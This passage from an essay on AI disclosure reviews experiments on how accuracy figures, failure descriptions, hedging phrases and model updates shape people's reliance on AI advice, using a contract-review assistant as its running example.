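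Participants who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who read 60% or 70%, or who were given no figure. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates. The stated accuracy still had an effect after this feedback, but its share of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it fell from 6.1% to 1.4%. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

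Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, varied how well the model did in the first half. When people saw it get only 55% right, the difference between a stated accuracy of 60% and one of 90% no longer had a detectable effect, but the difference between 50% and 90% still did.

A single accuracy figure, then, changes how often people follow a system overall, but it can't help them decide which predictions to follow, since it is the same for all of them. If a supplier exaggerates its system's accuracy, customers will accept more wrong suggestions along with the right ones. Feedback partly corrected this in the experiment, but the contract team gets very little feedback. The team may discover a missed liability cap three years later or never, so the supplier's figure could keep influencing the reviewers for a long time.

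### Descriptions of where an AI fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested a disclosure much closer to an informative limitation. They recruited 225 people and assigned each to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus a description of the AI's accuracy whenever an item was of a type the AI handled badly.

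The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. Of the 30 items each person saw, the AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary ones, two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, although participants read that it was 90%.

People with both the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone on hotel reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate without help. The more relevant comparison is with people who had the AI but not the descriptions, and it showed no significant overall difference in any task. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

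The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, but people who also saw the descriptions did not. For hotel reviews, the improvement over working alone came from the ordinary items, where people followed the AI more. Cabrera and colleagues think that describing some failures may also encourage people to rely on the AI elsewhere. That would be an advantage of disclosing specific limitations over warning that the AI "may make mistakes", which gives people no reason to trust any of its answers.

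The descriptions made no significant difference on the difficult hotel reviews. Each review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, choosing the opposite of its answer will be right for 80% of them. A participant who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answers in both difficult groups would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. On average, even participants who were given descriptions scored below the AI's own 73%.

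Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the descriptions for this task weren't actionable enough. The descriptions included a condition and a rate but no advice, the part of the four-part standard that tells users what to do. Advice such as "Choose the opposite answer" might have helped a good deal, though nobody tested it.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A system can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. All participants could look things up elsewhere. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the AI's answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" or an impersonal version such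 as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half hedged in the first person | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half hedged impersonally | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person version improved accuracy significantly. The impersonal version didn't, so small differences in wording may matter.

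Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so wrong answers were no more likely than right ones to begin with "I'm not sure." The phrase seems to have helped by prompting people to check, since it couldn't have shown them which answers were wrong. On answers with a first-person hedge, 34% reported doing their own internet search, compared with 23% on the other answers in the same group. People in this group did about equally well on hedged and unhedged answers, so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with all the answers.

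This worked because the AI was so bad. People without any AI did best and were faster. If the contract assistant were right 95% of the time and hedged at random, reviewers would find nothing wrong in 19 out of 20 extra checks and would probably soon stop making them. With an accurate system, hedges have to appear mainly on wrong answers to be worth the reader's time. Models' estimates of their own reliability are still too poor to assume that they will.

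People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. A developer that adds honest hedges to its product may therefore lose customers to competitors that leave them out.

How often people rely on an answer depends on the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The reported percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 responses. The gap between "pretty" and "fairly" could therefore easily be chance, but the gap between doubt and certainty is far too large to be. Nearly everyone will follow a model that says "I am certain", even when it has a one in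 three chance of being wrong.

### Whether the team does better

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with an AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

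When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

One of their examples has the same three tasks and AI accuracy as the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. On fake reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. On birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

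Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, which suggests that adding information to the screen isn't a reliable way to improve decisions. Neither confidence nor an explanation is quite the same as a stated limitation, so this doesn't settle whether disclosing limitations helps.

Since June 2023, AI systems have come to outperform most people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, a person who makes the final decision will worsen the result more often than before. This would strengthen the case for dividing the work in advance, so that the person and the AI each do only what they are better at. Only three of the 106 experiments tried that, and they found a small gain (g = 0.22) that could be due to chance.

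The manufacturer could base such a division on a stated limitation. If the software firm reports that the assistant is reliable on clean files but misses caps on scans, the manufacturer can have lawyers read every scan in full and spend less time on the clean files. Somebody has to make that decision once, and the reviewers no longer have to judge each clause as it comes up. I expect this to be more dependable than hoping six busy people remember the disclosure.

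Reviewers also need permission to act on what they know. Ogawa and colleagues interviewed 12 designers at an advertising company that had spent more than four years using an AI to predict the success of its adverts. The designers had to work with its scores whether or not they trusted them. Similarly, a reviewer who has to finish 20 contracts a day can't read every scan in full, however clear the warning is.

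### When an update changes the errors

People also learn where a system fails by using it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective. An AI that was right 80% of the time recommended an answer. Accepting a right answer earned four cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting everything earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could also decline a recommendation and earn nothing. To make money, they had to learn when the AI was wrong, for instance on blue squares.

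After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. The workers earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it introduced some, they did worse than workers whose AI had never improved.

In the earlier example, the AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the user takes over the other 20 and gets 14 right. An update then makes the AI right on 85 cases, but 10 of its 15 errors are on cases where the user has learned to trust it.

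| | Before the update | After it, with old habits | After it, with new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right where the user follows the AI | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 85 of 85 |
| Right where the user takes over | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 10.5 of 15 |
| Team total | 94 | 84 | 95.5 |

If the user keeps their old habits, the team loses ten correct decisions and does slightly worse than the new AI would alone. If the user knew exactly where the new errors were, the team would gain slightly from the same update. A change log that reported only "accuracy rose from 80% to 85%" would be true but would encourage the user to carry on as before.

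Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Real models can score far lower. When the researchers retrained a simple model for predicting deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its overall performance improved, but its compatibility score was only 40%.

Developers can reduce the problem during training by adding an extra penalty for new errors:

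new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old model got right

With λ = 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts double. A higher λ leads to fewer new errors but eventually reduces accuracy, although in the experiments developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

The software firm can't retrain the AI company's model, but it can run both versions on its 500 clauses, count the new mistakes and look for what they have in common. It could then tell customers, "The new version overlooks caps in footnotes, which the old one usually found." Often the mistakes will have no such simple pattern. Bansal and colleagues point out that updates may be too frequent, or their effects too complicated, for users to relearn each time. The game was also easier than real work, since its workers saw the result of every decision immediately. When OpenAI and Anthropic made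 changes without announcing them, users didn't know at first that they had anything to relearn.

### Documents and warnings at the moment of use

Together, these experiments suggest that documents and on-screen warnings have different strengths, though none compares the two directly. A document has room for test conditions, sample sizes and a strategy, but its readers have to remember it weeks later and recognise the cases it applies to. This is presumably why the pathologists got weekly reminders.

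Users don't have to remember a warning that appears when they need it. The software firm's system can detect that a file is a scan and display "Search this contract for liability caps yourself" above the results. But people start to ignore warnings that appear too often, so Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and making clear whether and how to overrule the AI.

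Such a warning also requires the system to detect the condition. Scans and German text are easy to detect, but a cap the assistant has overlooked is not, because the assistant would have marked it if it had detected it. The firm can only warn about the circumstances in which such failures are more common.

Practice can teach people things that neither format does. In *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues (2023) watched 14 designers learn to use AI tools for tasks such as designing a bracket for a ship's engine. Those who produced workable designs had systematically tested the tool's limits early on. A list of known failures could give the contract team a good starting point for such tests.

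### Little evidence on training data and settings

There is much less evidence on how people use information about training data than on how they use information about accuracy, failures and doubt. Yin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kennedy and others, in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. People paid most attention to the size of the training set, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the training data were relevant.

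This result is discouraging for training-data summaries. Other things being equal, a buyer with German contracts should prefer a model tuned on 2,000 German contracts to one tuned on 12,000 American ones, but the larger number may well look better. However, the experiment measured which model people preferred, not how well they worked with it afterwards.

Experiments that tell people about a system's settings and then measure their decisions seem even rarer. Recent research on reliance looks more at the conversation. *Is That Clear?* (2026), for example, studies the effects of clarifying questions and cites a 2025 experiment on explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a model's answers. The case for telling reviewers about settings therefore still rests on how much the settings change the results.

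### Objections to disclosure as a remedy

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have argued that mandated disclosure usually fails, whatever the product, because people face too many disclosures, skip most of them and can't make good use of the rest. The evidence on AI fits this fairly well. Few end users open model cards, and people shown an AI's error rate didn't work out that they should reverse its answers.

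Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise a different objection to transparency about algorithms. They argue that seeing inside a system doesn't mean understanding it, and that people who do understand it may have no power to change it. A novelist who finds her book in a training set has no such power unless a court will hear her case.

Both objections apply more strongly to disclosures meant for the public than to those meant for intermediaries, such as deployers, journalists and designers. Liao and colleagues asked 23 participants to design a feature around a text-summarising model. Nine planned for the feature to behave differently under different conditions, such as by summarising only long articles or blocking poor summaries. Ten tried to pass information about the model on to users. Several opposed some uses of the model after reading about possible harms. Users of the finished product would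 benefit from these choices even if they had never heard of a model card.

Writing a disclosure can also improve the system, which helps even users who ignore the disclosure. When Cai and colleagues prepared their slides, they couldn't answer the pathologists' questions about difficult kinds of tissue because nobody had labelled those cases. The team later added the labels, mainly to improve the model, and could then answer the questions. They also retrained the model on cases that pathologists found especially hard.

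Still, intermediaries have limits. Liao and colleagues studied design ideas, not finished products, and many of their participants said that in large companies someone else had usually decided what to build before they were involved. Intermediaries also have their own interests. A software firm that learns that the model reads scans badly can add a warning, send scans to a lawyer or say nothing. If the AI company has published the weakness, a journalist or a careful customer can at least ask the firm which it chose.
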